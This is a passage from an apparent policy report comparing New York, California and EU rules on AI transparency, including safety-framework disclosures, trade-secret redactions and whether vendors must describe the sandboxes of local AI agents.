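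New York's duties are nearly identical to California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) makes large developers describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, which is slightly stricter wording. A bill introduced in May, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have the state adopt minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028.

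Both states let developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger their cybersecurity, but developers must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Vendors could voluntarily do the same in their sandbox documentation, so that customers would at least know what was missing.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The code's documentation duty covers information for companies that build a model into their own products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, the European Commission explains. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where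 these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It does not go as far as calling for a description of the sandbox a customer uses.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a more general EU law that covers many kinds of software and devices, comes closer. Prighter's *Information and Instructions to the User* reproduces the list of what manufacturers will have to tell users, including the product's intended purpose and security environment, and where to report vulnerabilities. The vendor of a local agent could probably meet these requirements with a short, general statement that doesn't explain how the sandbox works.
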